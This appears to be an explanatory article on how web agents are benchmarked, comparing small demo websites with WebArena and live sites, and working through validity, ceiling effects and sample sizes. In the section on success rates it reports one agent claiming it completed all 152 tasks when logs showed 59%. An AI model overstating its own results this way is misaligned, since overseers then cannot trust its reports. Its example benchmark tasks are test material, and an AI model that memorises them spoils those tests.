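# What small demo websites can and cannot show about web agents, compared with realistic benchmarks such as WebArena

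## How web agents work and the three kinds of website they are tested on

A web agent is a language model connected to a web browser. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between pages to complete a task that a person describes in ordinary words, such as finding a product or changing an account setting. Researchers test web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. The tasks run on small demo websites built for the test, on self-hosted copies (real website software running on the researchers' own machines), or on live public websites. Demo websites are the cheapest and the easiest to control. How well their results hold on larger, messier sites depends partly on how the agent works and partly on what the researchers want to learn.

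### How an agent carries out a task

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that fits most web agents. At each step, the model receives the task *i*, an observation *o*ₜ of the current page, and some record of earlier actions and observations. It returns one action, *a*ₜ. The browser carries out that action, the site's software determines the next state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the resulting page becomes the input to the next step.

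An agent can receive the page as a screenshot, as its underlying code (HTML, which the browser holds as a tree of elements called the DOM), or as an accessibility tree. An accessibility tree is a text outline that gives the role, text and properties of the page's buttons, links and fields, and it is much shorter than the code. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents this outline with every element numbered, so the model only had to pick a number to select an element.

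Suppose the task is to put an HP inkjet fax machine into the cart of an online shop. The agent starts on the front page, where the outline lists the shop's departments, and the model chooses the link for office electronics. The outline of the page that loads, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce in their instructions to the model, includes a link naming a renewed HP fax machine, the text "$279.49", and buttons for "Add to Cart" (element 1757), "Add to Wish List" (1760) and "Add to Compare" (1761). The model returns the action "click 1757". The shop's software adds the machine to the cart and sends back an updated page. The model finds the item there and issues a stop action, which ends the run. If the task had been to find the price, the stop action would have included the answer, $279.49. Zhou and colleagues also cut an agent off after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when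 it kept repeating one action on an unchanged page.

The harness is the software around the model, and it consists of the prompts, the format in which the model receives pages, the permitted actions, the memory and the rules for retrying. Small changes to the harness can affect results a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. After they deleted the instruction, its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

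Whole harnesses differ by more than that. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) ran the same models through several harnesses on the same 152 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 57.2% of them in the OpenHands harness and 82.2% in OpenManus. But GPT-5.6 Luna did worst in OpenManus, at 59.2%, so no harness was best for every model. Each figure comes from a single run, and gaps of a few points mean little, but a gap of 25 points over 152 tasks is far larger than chance would produce. A web benchmark score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

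That score is usually a success rate, the share of tasks that the scoring program or judge counts as completed. Each task is normally scored all or nothing. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) removed all partial credit in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. In WebPageBench, an agent that buys the right train ticket on the wrong tariff scores zero, even though it meets six of the seven conditions. The agent's own report of success does not count. GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenManus reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the sites' logs it completed 59%.

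### Single-page exercises and demo websites

Websites change, so a test on live sites can't be repeated exactly. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues addressed this problem in *World of Bits* (2017). They asked crowdworkers to write questions and answer them on real websites, then stored the web traffic to make an approximate offline version of each site. MiniWoB, the part of their work that lasted, is a collection of exercises that each fit on one artificial page of 160 by 210 pixels, a small fraction of a phone screen.

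The Farama Foundation's *Environments List* describes the exercises. In many, the agent operates a single control, such as by clicking a named button, picking a date, ticking certain checkboxes or moving a slider. Others imitate part of a real service, such as an email inbox, a login form or a flight search. A few have little to do with the web, such as bisecting an angle or winning at tic-tac-toe. In the example on the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page, the instruction is "Click button ONE." The task's page has two buttons, and one click finishes the task.

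Liu and colleagues added harder exercises in 2018 under the name MiniWoB++. These have longer sequences (up to twelve checkboxes instead of six), instructions that use synonyms of the words on the page, and forms whose fields change order. The collection suited the research of the time, in which programs learned by trial and error and needed very many short runs with an automatic reward. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) reports human-level mean performance across the suite, mainly due to training on far more human demonstrations than earlier work had used.

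Demo websites have since grown, but they are still small compared with real services. Emelyanov and colleagues built six mock sites for WebPageBench: a marketplace, a bookstore, a grocery service, rail ticketing, hotel search and a document store. The marketplace has only 42 products. Builders of such small sites determine everything on them, so they can record each action on the page or replace one control without changing the rest.

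### WebArena and the self-hosted copy

WebArena came out of dissatisfaction with such simplified settings. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories and built a working site for each of the four most prominent. All four run real software:

- The shop uses Adobe Magento, an open-source e-commerce platform, and has about 90,000 products with prices, descriptions and reviews from actual online stores.
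- The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, with 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities.
- The site for software developers is a copy of GitLab with 300 code repositories.
- The content management site is Magento's administration portal, where a shop owner manages products and orders, filled with the vendor's sample data.

WebArena supplements these sites with a map of the northeastern United States from OpenStreetMap, an offline English Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad. The agent starts logged in as a user with a history. On the shopping site, for example, that user has placed more than 35 orders over two years. Each website comes as a self-contained package with its own database, and a tester can return it to its starting state in a minute or less.

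Zhou and colleagues produced the benchmark's 812 tasks from 241 templates, an average of 3.3 tasks per template. A template is a sentence with blanks, such as a request to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with the site names left blank. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in effort. For example, copying ("forking") every GitLab repository that belongs to Facebook takes many more clicks than the few needed to copy one named repository.

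When a task changes something on the site, a program scores the result, regardless of the steps the agent took. If the task was to ask on the New York forum whether you need a car there, the program finds the newest post, checks that its address belongs to the right forum and looks for the required words in the text. When the task is a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It checks for an exact match, looks for a required phrase, or uses GPT-4 to check whether the two mean the same thing. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop lists no telephone number, so the correct answer to a request for it is "N/A". Later audits found faults in this scoring.

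When WebArena launched, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, working on one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.24%, and half of their failures came from misreading instructions or leaving work unfinished. The GPT-4 model dates from 2023, and later agents have scored far higher.

### Live websites

Live-web benchmarks test agents on real public websites instead of copies. WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Later benchmarks are broader. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 1,550 tasks on 800 sites. Agents on the live web encounter advertisements, cookie banners, unusual calendars and other things that a designer of test pages might leave out.

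In exchange, the tester gives up control over the test conditions. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, checked the WebVoyager tasks by hand and found more than 75 with fixed dates. Many of these dates had already passed, which makes a task such as booking a hotel room for January 2024 impossible. Testers had moved such dates forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty, since a later month can mean more clicks through a calendar. Location also matters, because European visitors see consent banners that others do not, and ESPN shows different sports on its front page in different countries. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that defences against automated visitors, such as CAPTCHAs, already interfere with these tests and will probably become stricter.

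Researchers use different names for these kinds of test. Dong and colleagues label MiniWoB "synthetic", WebArena "semi-real" and WebVoyager "real". Akkil and colleagues put WebArena among "simple mock websites", and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) groups it with World of Bits as self-hosted. Dong and colleagues' labels are the most useful for judging what a test can show. A shop with 90,000 products on a real e-commerce platform and a mock marketplace with 42 products are both artificial in some sense, but their pages are very different for an agent.

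### Realism, repeatability and scale

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice among test sites as a "benchmark trilemma" between realism, repeatability and scale. Live sites are realistic, but they change over time. Nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, an earlier collection drawn from 137 real websites, went out of date within two years. Controlled sites such as WebArena stay the same, but they lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of real sites. Both kinds are hard to scale because people have to write and check the tasks. One benchmark that simulates a software company took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks.

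Yuan and colleagues tried to get all three at once by having AI systems generate the websites, add pop-ups and delays to them, and test whether each task could be solved. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Their claim that this resolves the trilemma seems too strong. The generator borrows designs and data from real sites, but the final check shows only that a task can be solved, not that an agent would perform similarly on a site people use. The added disturbances also include only those the designers thought of.

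Tests on fixed sites are also not fully repeatable. The Farama Foundation warns that 25 of its 128 MiniWoB++ exercises can vary between runs even from the same random starting point, because of animation timing and similar details. The model may vary even when the site behaves identically every time, so one run is only a single sample of the agent's behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) points to randomness in how models generate text and to changes in the services that supply them.

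### Three kinds of validity

Whether a test is good enough depends on the claim that it has to support. Methodologists separate three questions here.

**Internal validity** is how well a study shows that the thing it changed caused the difference it found. WebPageBench has a good design for this because its software can show the same task with either a pop-up calendar or a plain date field, while the instruction and success conditions stay the same. If success falls, the date control is responsible. The swap also changes the page's code and the number of clicks, however, so the test doesn't show which aspect of the control caused the drop, and the public leaderboard does not yet separate results for these versions. If two teams ran different agents on live websites, one from Germany and one from the United States, the gap between the agents' results could come from the agents or from differences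 in the consent banners.

**External validity** is how far a finding holds on other sites, tasks, models and settings. A date field that an agent cannot fill in on a mock hotel site might cause no trouble on a real site that offers another way to enter the date. Emelyanov and colleagues write that their mock sites do not measure performance on production websites, which have defences against bots, real payment systems and changing content.

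A score has **construct validity** if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Akkil and colleagues judged about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks to be relatively easy, with answers, such as the men's 100-metre world record, that a model may remember from training or find with one search. If an agent answers from memory, the task does not measure how well it uses websites, even if the website is real. A scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires evaluators to test for or otherwise address memorization and other rival explanations. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or did not define it.

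Authors use these terms differently. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses "internal validity" to mean whether scores reflect the underlying capability, which is close to construct validity as defined above. In its example, a tight limit on how much text an agent may process distorts a test of the agent's general ability. If the claim is only about that agent under that limit, the score is accurate, but it may not hold under other limits.

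All three questions come up in research on deployment-context effects, which are changes in what the same model does or achieves because of its setting. A model might refuse a request in a chat window but carry it out when it has a browser to operate. It might complete a purchase on a clean page but fail when a pop-up covers the button. *StressWeb* (2026) introduces disturbances of this general sort in a controlled way so that researchers can trace a failure to its cause. A model might also book a room on a demo site but fail to book one through the real hotel service. To show that the setting caused any of these differences, researchers have to hold the model and the task constant while changing the setting, which demo websites make easy. Whether the effect is the same size elsewhere is a question of external validity.

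### Realism and difficulty

Critics often call demo websites both artificial and easy. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Artificial pages can be very hard for agents. One MiniWoB++ exercise shows a tiny imitation of a social media feed and requires the agent to act on every matching post, which takes up to 12 steps. Liu and colleagues' method succeeded 0% of the time on this exercise, although it reached 100% on the basic checkbox exercise. Yuan and colleagues set three levels of difficulty on sites that all came from the same generator and were equally artificial. Average success across their models and set-ups was 73.9% at the lowest level, 54.8% at the middle level and 28.1% at the highest.

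Real pages can be easy. When Akkil and colleagues tested Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on live websites, it completed every task on Apple's site and 35% of those on Booking.com.

Difficulty, unlike realism, also depends on the agent. On the same exercise, with up to twelve checkboxes, Liu and colleagues' agent scored 0% when trained with a standard method and 84% when trained with their own.

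A study on a demo website may have either of two problems, which need different fixes. If the tasks are too easy, nearly every run succeeds and there is little room for a difference to show. This is called a ceiling effect, and harder tasks on the same site can fix it. Harder tasks don't address the concern that real sites behave differently, and moving to a real site doesn't help if the tasks there are still too easy. Yuan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of tasks can matter even when realism stays constant. When they took screenshots away from Gemini 3 Pro and left it only the page code, its success rate fell by 6.3 points on the easiest tasks and by 23.2 points on the hardest. The harder tasks were also more visual by design, which probably explains part of the larger drop. Still, a researcher who had used only the easy tasks would have concluded that the model hardly needed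 screenshots.

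## Theory: how task difficulty changes the size of a measured effect

Removing screenshots lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score far more on WebForge's hardest tasks than on its easiest. A ceiling effect accounts for part of that difference. Two simple models help estimate how much a ceiling at 100%, or a floor at 0%, distorts a result. One treats a task as a single hurdle, and the other as a series of steps.

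### The logistic model

The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. An agent that completes 98% of its tasks has odds of 49 to 1, and one that completes half of them has odds of 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 3.9 for a success rate of 98%, 0 for 50% and −2.9 for 5%. Unlike a percentage, it has no upper or lower limit. The logistic model adds up the influences on success on this scale:

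log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + context effect

Without the last term, this is the Rasch model, which comes from research on intelligence and school tests. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies it to AI agents by giving each combination of model and harness one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. When the two numbers are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The ability number can include the effects of the harness's quality and its tools, and the difficulty number can include the effects of strict scoring or a broken task. The context effect therefore appears only as a difference in log-odds between two settings, not by itself in an ordinary table of scores.

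Suppose a site replaces a plain date field with an awkward calendar, and this has a context effect of −0.8, which multiplies the odds of success by about 0.45, whatever they were before. If an agent completed 98% of tasks with the plain field, its odds fall from 49:1 to 22:1, a success rate of about 95.7%. An agent that completed 50% falls to 31%, and one that completed 5% falls to about 2.3%.

| Success before the change | Success after it | Points lost | Failure rate multiplied by | Runs needed in each setting |
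|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95.7% | 2.3 | 2.2 | about 870 |
| 90% | 80.2% | 9.8 | 2.0 | about 200 |
| 50% | 31.0% | 19.0 | 1.4 | about 100 |
| 5% | 2.3% | 2.7 | 1.03 | about 760 |

For a small context effect *c* and a success rate *P*, the success rate changes by roughly *c* × *P*(1 − *P*). The product *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.02 at 98% and 0.05 at 5%. The small loss at high success rates is a ceiling effect, and the small loss at low success rates is a floor effect. In the model, the calendar has the same context effect *c* in every row of the table.

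The same arithmetic applies to any outcome with two possible values. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a chat window, giving it a browser may considerably weaken its tendency to refuse while letting only a few more requests through.

### How many runs a study needs

The last column of the table gives the number of runs that a study needs in each setting to have 80% power at the 5% significance level. With 80% power, a study detects a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. For success rates *P*₁ and *P*₂, the usual approximation is

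*n* = 7.85 × [*P*₁(1 − *P*₁) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)] / (*P*₁ − *P*₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. At the 98% baseline, the study has to detect a difference of 2.3 points and needs about 870 runs per setting. At the 50% baseline, the difference is 19 points and 100 runs are enough. Runs at 98% also vary less from sample to sample, which helps, but the difference shrinks much faster than the noise.

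With only 100 runs per setting at the 98% baseline, a researcher should expect about two failures with the plain field and four with the calendar, and would detect the effect only about one time in six.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) concludes that a test task is most informative about a language model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied this idea to coding agents by choosing each task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability. Results on 25 such tasks predicted an agent's success rate on all 500 tasks with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 points when the prediction was simply the success rate on 25 random tasks.

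A web-agent study could use a pilot to find tasks that the agent completes about half the time. The main comparison then needs fresh runs in both settings. Bad luck in the pilot will make some tasks look harder than they are, and those tasks will seem to get easier when the agent tries them again.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about tasks in general. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. A study that gets its 870 runs by repeating 87 tasks ten times each therefore provides less evidence about other tasks than a study of 870 different tasks. Using the same tasks in both settings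 partly makes up for this, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out of the comparison.

### The step model

Web tasks usually take several actions, and one wrong action can ruin the result. If a task has *n* necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

probability of success = *p*ⁿ

Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right on a clean page and 97% on a cluttered one. Over three steps, its success rates are 97% and 91%. Over 30 steps, they are 74% and 40%. By the formula above, a researcher would need about 260 runs per setting to detect the difference on the short task and about 30 on the long one. The gap reaches its maximum of 39 points at 54 steps, then narrows as both rates approach zero. At 300 steps, the agent succeeds 5% of the time on the clean page and almost never on the cluttered one.

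On the log-odds scale, the context effect stays the same as tasks get harder in the logistic model, but it grows with the length of the task in the step model, from 1.1 over three steps to 1.4 over 30. It grows because the cluttered page adds a little risk at every action. A short demo task would then miss part of the effect even without a ceiling, because the agent has fewer chances to go wrong.

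Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, and assumed that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of that time. Doubling the length then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

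In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, because later fits suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that such fits can't establish whether it does. Even if every task has a constant risk per minute, some tasks are riskier than others, and the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the less risky ones. A curve drawn across all tasks then flattens, as if agents became more reliable towards the end of a task.

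Zhao therefore varied task length directly. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on these steps was lower in the long version every time. Longer lists in the prompt probably caused the largest part of the drop. These were artificial exercises, not web tasks, but they give a reason to doubt that an agent's reliability per click on a small page will hold on a page with far more text.

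Errors may also make later steps more likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Failed edits may cluster in hard tasks, so the first failure need not have caused the later ones. Either way, multiplying the average success rates of single steps gives the wrong success rate for the whole task.

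Recovering from errors can narrow the gap in success rate between the two pages. Suppose the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors. The share of steps with a lasting error then falls from 1% to 0.2% on the clean page and from 3% to 0.6% on the cluttered one. Over 30 steps, the agent succeeds 94% of the time on the clean page and 83% on the cluttered one, a gap of 11 points instead of 34.

Wang and colleagues illustrate recovery with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are still going. They chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from real agents.

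They also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Runs in which agents repair their errors are less likely to fail, so a sample of only failed runs makes recovery look rarer than it is.

How well an agent recovers from mistakes can depend on the website. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, reports that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse when nothing signalled a problem, and they tended to leave out small steps at the end of a long procedure. A demo form that shows a red message beside each invalid field could therefore hide a weakness that would matter on a site that silently discards the entry, even if the agent made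 the same number of initial mistakes on both sites.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a pop-up lowers an agent's success rate from 98% to 95.7% on a demo site and from 50% to 31% on a self-hosted copy. The drop is 2.3 percentage points on the demo site and 19 on the copy, but the change in log-odds is −0.8 on both. The effect of the pop-up depends on the site, which statisticians call an interaction, only when it is measured in percentage points. The larger drop on the copy therefore doesn't by itself show that pop-ups do more harm on realistic sites.

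*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research. In its hypothetical experiment, people learn material under two conditions, and their recall drops more in one condition than in the other. The larger drop does not prove that forgetting is faster in that condition, because recall is only an indirect measure of the information in memory, and the relationship between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible relationships. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower under the fourth.

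Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example they credit to Loftus. On a 100 km trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when the starting speed is 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes when it is 60 km/h. Ceiling and floor effects are the most familiar case of this problem, but Wagenmakers and colleagues show that it can also arise when no score is near a limit.

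A crossover interaction, in which the order of the conditions reverses, remains under every change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. For example, if a pop-up lowered an agent's success on one site and raised it on another, no such change could make the two effects equal. An interaction without a crossover is "removable" because some change of scale will make it disappear. In *The monotonic linear model*, Dunn and Anderson (2024) have since developed a statistical test for removable interactions.

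Whether a removable interaction matters depends on the claim. A shop owner who wants to know how many orders an agent will get wrong needs percentages, and a loss of 19 points is much bigger than one of 2.3. Testing whether realism makes pop-ups more disruptive requires a scale on which equal disruptions have equal size. Log-odds are a reasonable candidate, but they may not be the right scale.

Bulut partly tests whether effects add up in log-odds, using 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Bulut modelled the log-odds of success as the effect of the model plus the effect of the harness, minus the difficulty of the task, with an extra term for pairs of model and harness that did better or worse than this sum. The extra term would be zero if the effects simply added up. It was small but not zero. Among the 35 runs that allowed a proper comparison, it accounted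 for 5% of the variation in ability, compared with 81% for the model and 14% for the harness.

Bulut then predicted the results of 36 runs from other runs with the same model and other runs with the same harness. Adding effects in log-odds gave an average error of 7.4 points, and adding them in percentage points gave 13.7. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the errors were 4.1 and 12.1 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of log-odds, because the percentage rule used raw averages, and a harness's raw average depends on which models people ran in it. On SWE-bench Verified, averaging the same model's other runs did about as well as the log-odds method, with an error of 7.2 points.

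Some exceptions were large. In one company's harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o reached only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. When a harness helps one model and hurts another, the result is a crossover interaction, which changing the scale can't remove.

### WebForge as a test of the theory

WebForge offers an unusually good chance to check these ideas against web agents, because the same generator produced easy and hard tasks. Yuan and colleagues define difficulty by seven features of a task:

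- the number of page changes
- the number of options on a page
- the number of actions on a page
- the reliance on images
- the density of the information
- the amount of reasoning
- the risk of irreversible mistakes

Each feature can be low, medium or high. A Level 1 task has at most two features at medium and none at high. A Level 2 task has at least two at medium and at most one at high, and a Level 3 task has at least two at high and two more at medium.

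In one Level 3 task, the agent has to book a wedding venue in May 2026. It must use a colour-coded price calendar to find a date in one of the two cheaper tiers, and a separate chart to check that the white roses are in peak bloom that day. The user would like a Saturday, and the only one that fits is 16 May. The agent then books for 80 guests with premium catering and reports a confirmation code and the total price, $11,440 including a 10% fee. The planned solution has 17 steps. The key to the price calendar is inside an image, so an agent that receives only the page's code will struggle to read it.

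Yuan and colleagues tested 14 configurations on 934 tasks. Twelve were different models, and the other two were Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash without screenshots. Gemini 3 Pro's results were as follows.

| Level | Tasks | With screenshots | Without | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Gap in points if the log-odds gap had stayed at 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 86.4% | 80.1% | 6.3 | 0.46 | 6.3 |
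| 2 | 340 | 82.1% | 61.8% | 20.3 | 1.04 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 293 | 58.0% | 34.8% | 23.2 | 0.95 | 11.3 |

If the ceiling alone explained why the gap grew, the gap in log-odds would be the same at every level, and the gap in points would have grown from 6.3 to 11.3. It actually grew to 23.2, so the ceiling accounts for about 5 of the 17 extra points. The harder levels also rely more on images, which could explain the rest.

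The results support this when tasks are grouped by how much they rely on images. On tasks where the agent could find everything in the text, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.8% with screenshots and 87.4% without. On the most visual tasks, it scored 55.8% with screenshots and 28.9% without. The gap in log-odds rises from about 0.35 to 1.13. The most visual tasks also tend to be harder in other ways, so this breakdown doesn't completely isolate the effect of vision.

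The gap at Level 1 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.9 if the runs with and without screenshots are treated as independent samples. However, Gemini 3 Flash shows the same pattern, with gaps of 0.24, 0.98 and 0.96 at Levels 1, 2 and 3. All 14 configurations failed the same 5% of tasks at Level 1 and the same 24% at Level 3, so some tasks may also be faulty. Leaving out the unsolved tasks at every level changes Gemini 3 Pro's gaps to about 0.6, 1.3 and 1.3, so the jump after Level 1 remains.

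The interaction is still removable in Loftus's sense, because screenshots help at every difficulty level and some other scale could make the three gaps equal. The evidence that vision matters more on the harder tasks comes from both the scores and what those tasks require, as in the wedding example.

The step model fits Gemini 3 Pro's results surprisingly well. With screenshots, the model took an average of 12 browser actions at Level 1, 22 at Level 2 and 45 at Level 3, and its success rates correspond to a reliability of about 99% per action at all three levels. For Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, reliability per action falls from 96.7% to 96.1% and then 95.2%, so its individual actions are also less reliable on harder tasks. These figures are rough because the action counts include wasted actions and retries, which increase when an agent is struggling.

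WebForge also shows a clear floor effect. GPT-5 Mini beat the smaller GPT-5 Nano by 42.3 percentage points at Level 2 (68.2% to 25.9%), but by only 22.6 points on the hardest tasks, at Level 3 (28.7% to 6.1%). The difference in log-odds was 1.8 at both levels. The gap in percentage points shrank because GPT-5 Nano's score was already low at Level 2 and had little room to fall.

### A ceiling on real software

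WebForge's sites are artificial, but a ceiling can also appear with real software, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*. The firm, which tests AI models, wrote 52 tasks for the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with the files in a real OneDrive folder. The agents received only screenshots and worked by clicking and typing. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

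GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These models lost most of their points on two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, they scored between 99.5% and 100%. The order of the top four therefore depends on two tasks, and is very weak evidence of which model is best at office work in a browser.

Artificial Analysis also tested the models on the same tasks with tools for running code instead of a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. A model that starts at 98% can't gain more than 2 points, so the scores can't distinguish a slightly better way of working from a much better one. Costs aren't capped in this way, and switching from the browser to code cut the cost of an attempt from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus and from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra. When nearly every run succeeds, the cost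 of an attempt or the number of actions can still show that one setting is harder to work in than another.

More attempts at the same tasks would have had limited benefit, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items the model got wrong on every attempt. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder by removing shortcuts and building on the parts that had caused failures. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the top models by browser skill. WebForge's hardest level did separate the models tested on it, but those models are older, and the best completed only 58% of the tasks.

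The research institute Epoch AI reached a similar view of OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks on a working Linux computer. Near-perfect scores would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks. Harder tasks can still run on existing sites, as WebChoreArena's tasks run on WebArena's sites.

### What "no difference found" means

Suppose an agent completes 98 of 100 runs on a clean demo site and 98 of 100 on a version with pop-ups. For tasks this easy on similar pages, pop-ups are unlikely to lower the success rate by more than about five percentage points, which is useful to know if the agent will only be used for such tasks. But the result is weak evidence that the agent copes with pop-ups in general, because the 95% interval for their effect runs from about −2 to +2 in log-odds. An effect of −2 would cut a success rate of 50% to 12%.

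If the agent had completed 50 of 100 runs on each version, the interval would be only about −0.55 to +0.55. At the lower end, the pop-ups would reduce a success rate of 50% to about 37%. Both studies have the same number of runs and observed difference of zero, but the second rules out a much wider range of possible effects.

A clear difference on an easy suite deserves attention. If pop-ups reduce success from 98% to 88%, the effect is −1.9 in log-odds, more than twice as large on that scale as a drop from 50% to 31%. The main danger of easy tasks is that they hide moderate effects. Tasks with only three steps also can't show how an effect grows over a long task.

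Very hard suites can mislead researchers in the same way. If the agent completes 2 of 100 runs on each version, the interval is again about −2 to +2, because two successes provide as little information as two failures. A researcher might conclude that pop-ups don't matter on difficult, realistic sites, when the agent was failing for other reasons before any pop-up appeared. The first GPT-4 agents on WebArena completed 14% of tasks, which is low enough for this to be a concern. An effect of −0.8 would have reduced their success rate to about 7%, a loss of 7 points, while an agent that completes half the tasks would lose 19 points.

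## Experiments on small purpose-built websites

Researchers who build their own website can change one feature at a time, check each step of a task, start every run from the same state, and let an agent make mistakes that would cost people money on the real web.

### What researchers gain from controlling the site

Detailed logs can show which part of a task went wrong. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiniWeb, a set of 65 small linked websites, and divides its 369 tasks into basic skills such as typing, choosing from a list and dragging. In one task, the agent has to search a map site for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a particular café. The agent Fara1.5-4B opened the right café but never set the rating. MiniWeb checks each step separately, whereas a check of the final page alone might have counted this attempt as a success.

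Designers can also include actions that ordinary benchmarks rarely test. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a language model label the skills in 15,700 tasks from WebArena and three other collections, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. In MiniWeb, all ten agents did worst on dragging, passing 12.4% of those steps on average, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. MiniWeb has few dragging steps, so the figures for single agents are rough. The best agents passed 24%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

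Some experiments would be dangerous on live sites. An agent that falls for a real scam could send money or personal data to criminals, and scam sites often disappear before anyone can repeat the test. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses copies of reported scam sites rebuilt on the researchers' own machines, where a payment transfers no money.

Controlled sites can also be reset to exactly the same starting state or deliberately started from a different one. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, built 94 mock web applications for training agents. The same mail application can open with an empty inbox or a large backlog of messages, without any change to its code. WebPageBench gives each run its own web address, site state and log, so runs can't interfere with each other. When a booking date has passed, the software moves all the task's dates forward by the same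 amount and rewrites the instruction to match.

### Changing one control: WebPageBench

Emelyanov and colleagues wrote 65 original tasks for WebPageBench by hand and produced 87 variants from 25 of them. Of these variants, 82 differ from the original in a single setting, and the other five change three controls on the same screen. Twelve of the 82 only switch the page to a dark colour theme, which leaves 70 that test a different control.

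On the hotel site, for example, an agent may have to enter the number of guests through a pop-up, plus and minus buttons, a drop-down list or a row of buttons. All four controls send the server the same record of the number of rooms and guests. The scoring program reads only these records, called typed events, so it applies the same test whichever control the agent used. In the train-ticket task, it checks seven conditions: the right departure city, arrival city, date, train and tariff, an item in the basket, and a successful payment. The events can occur in any order.

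The six sites imitate widely used services but have no brand names. On the bookstore site, a program replaced 75 authors' names and 229 titles with invented ones, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorized training data.

The effect of a control is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. WebPageBench offers a good way to measure such effects, but its published results still combine the two rates, so they do not yet provide a measurement.

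One run of the suite would not be enough to show whether an alternative hotel control affects an agent's success, because each alternative appears in only about five tasks. If an agent passed four of those tasks with the original control and two with the alternative, chance could easily explain the difference.

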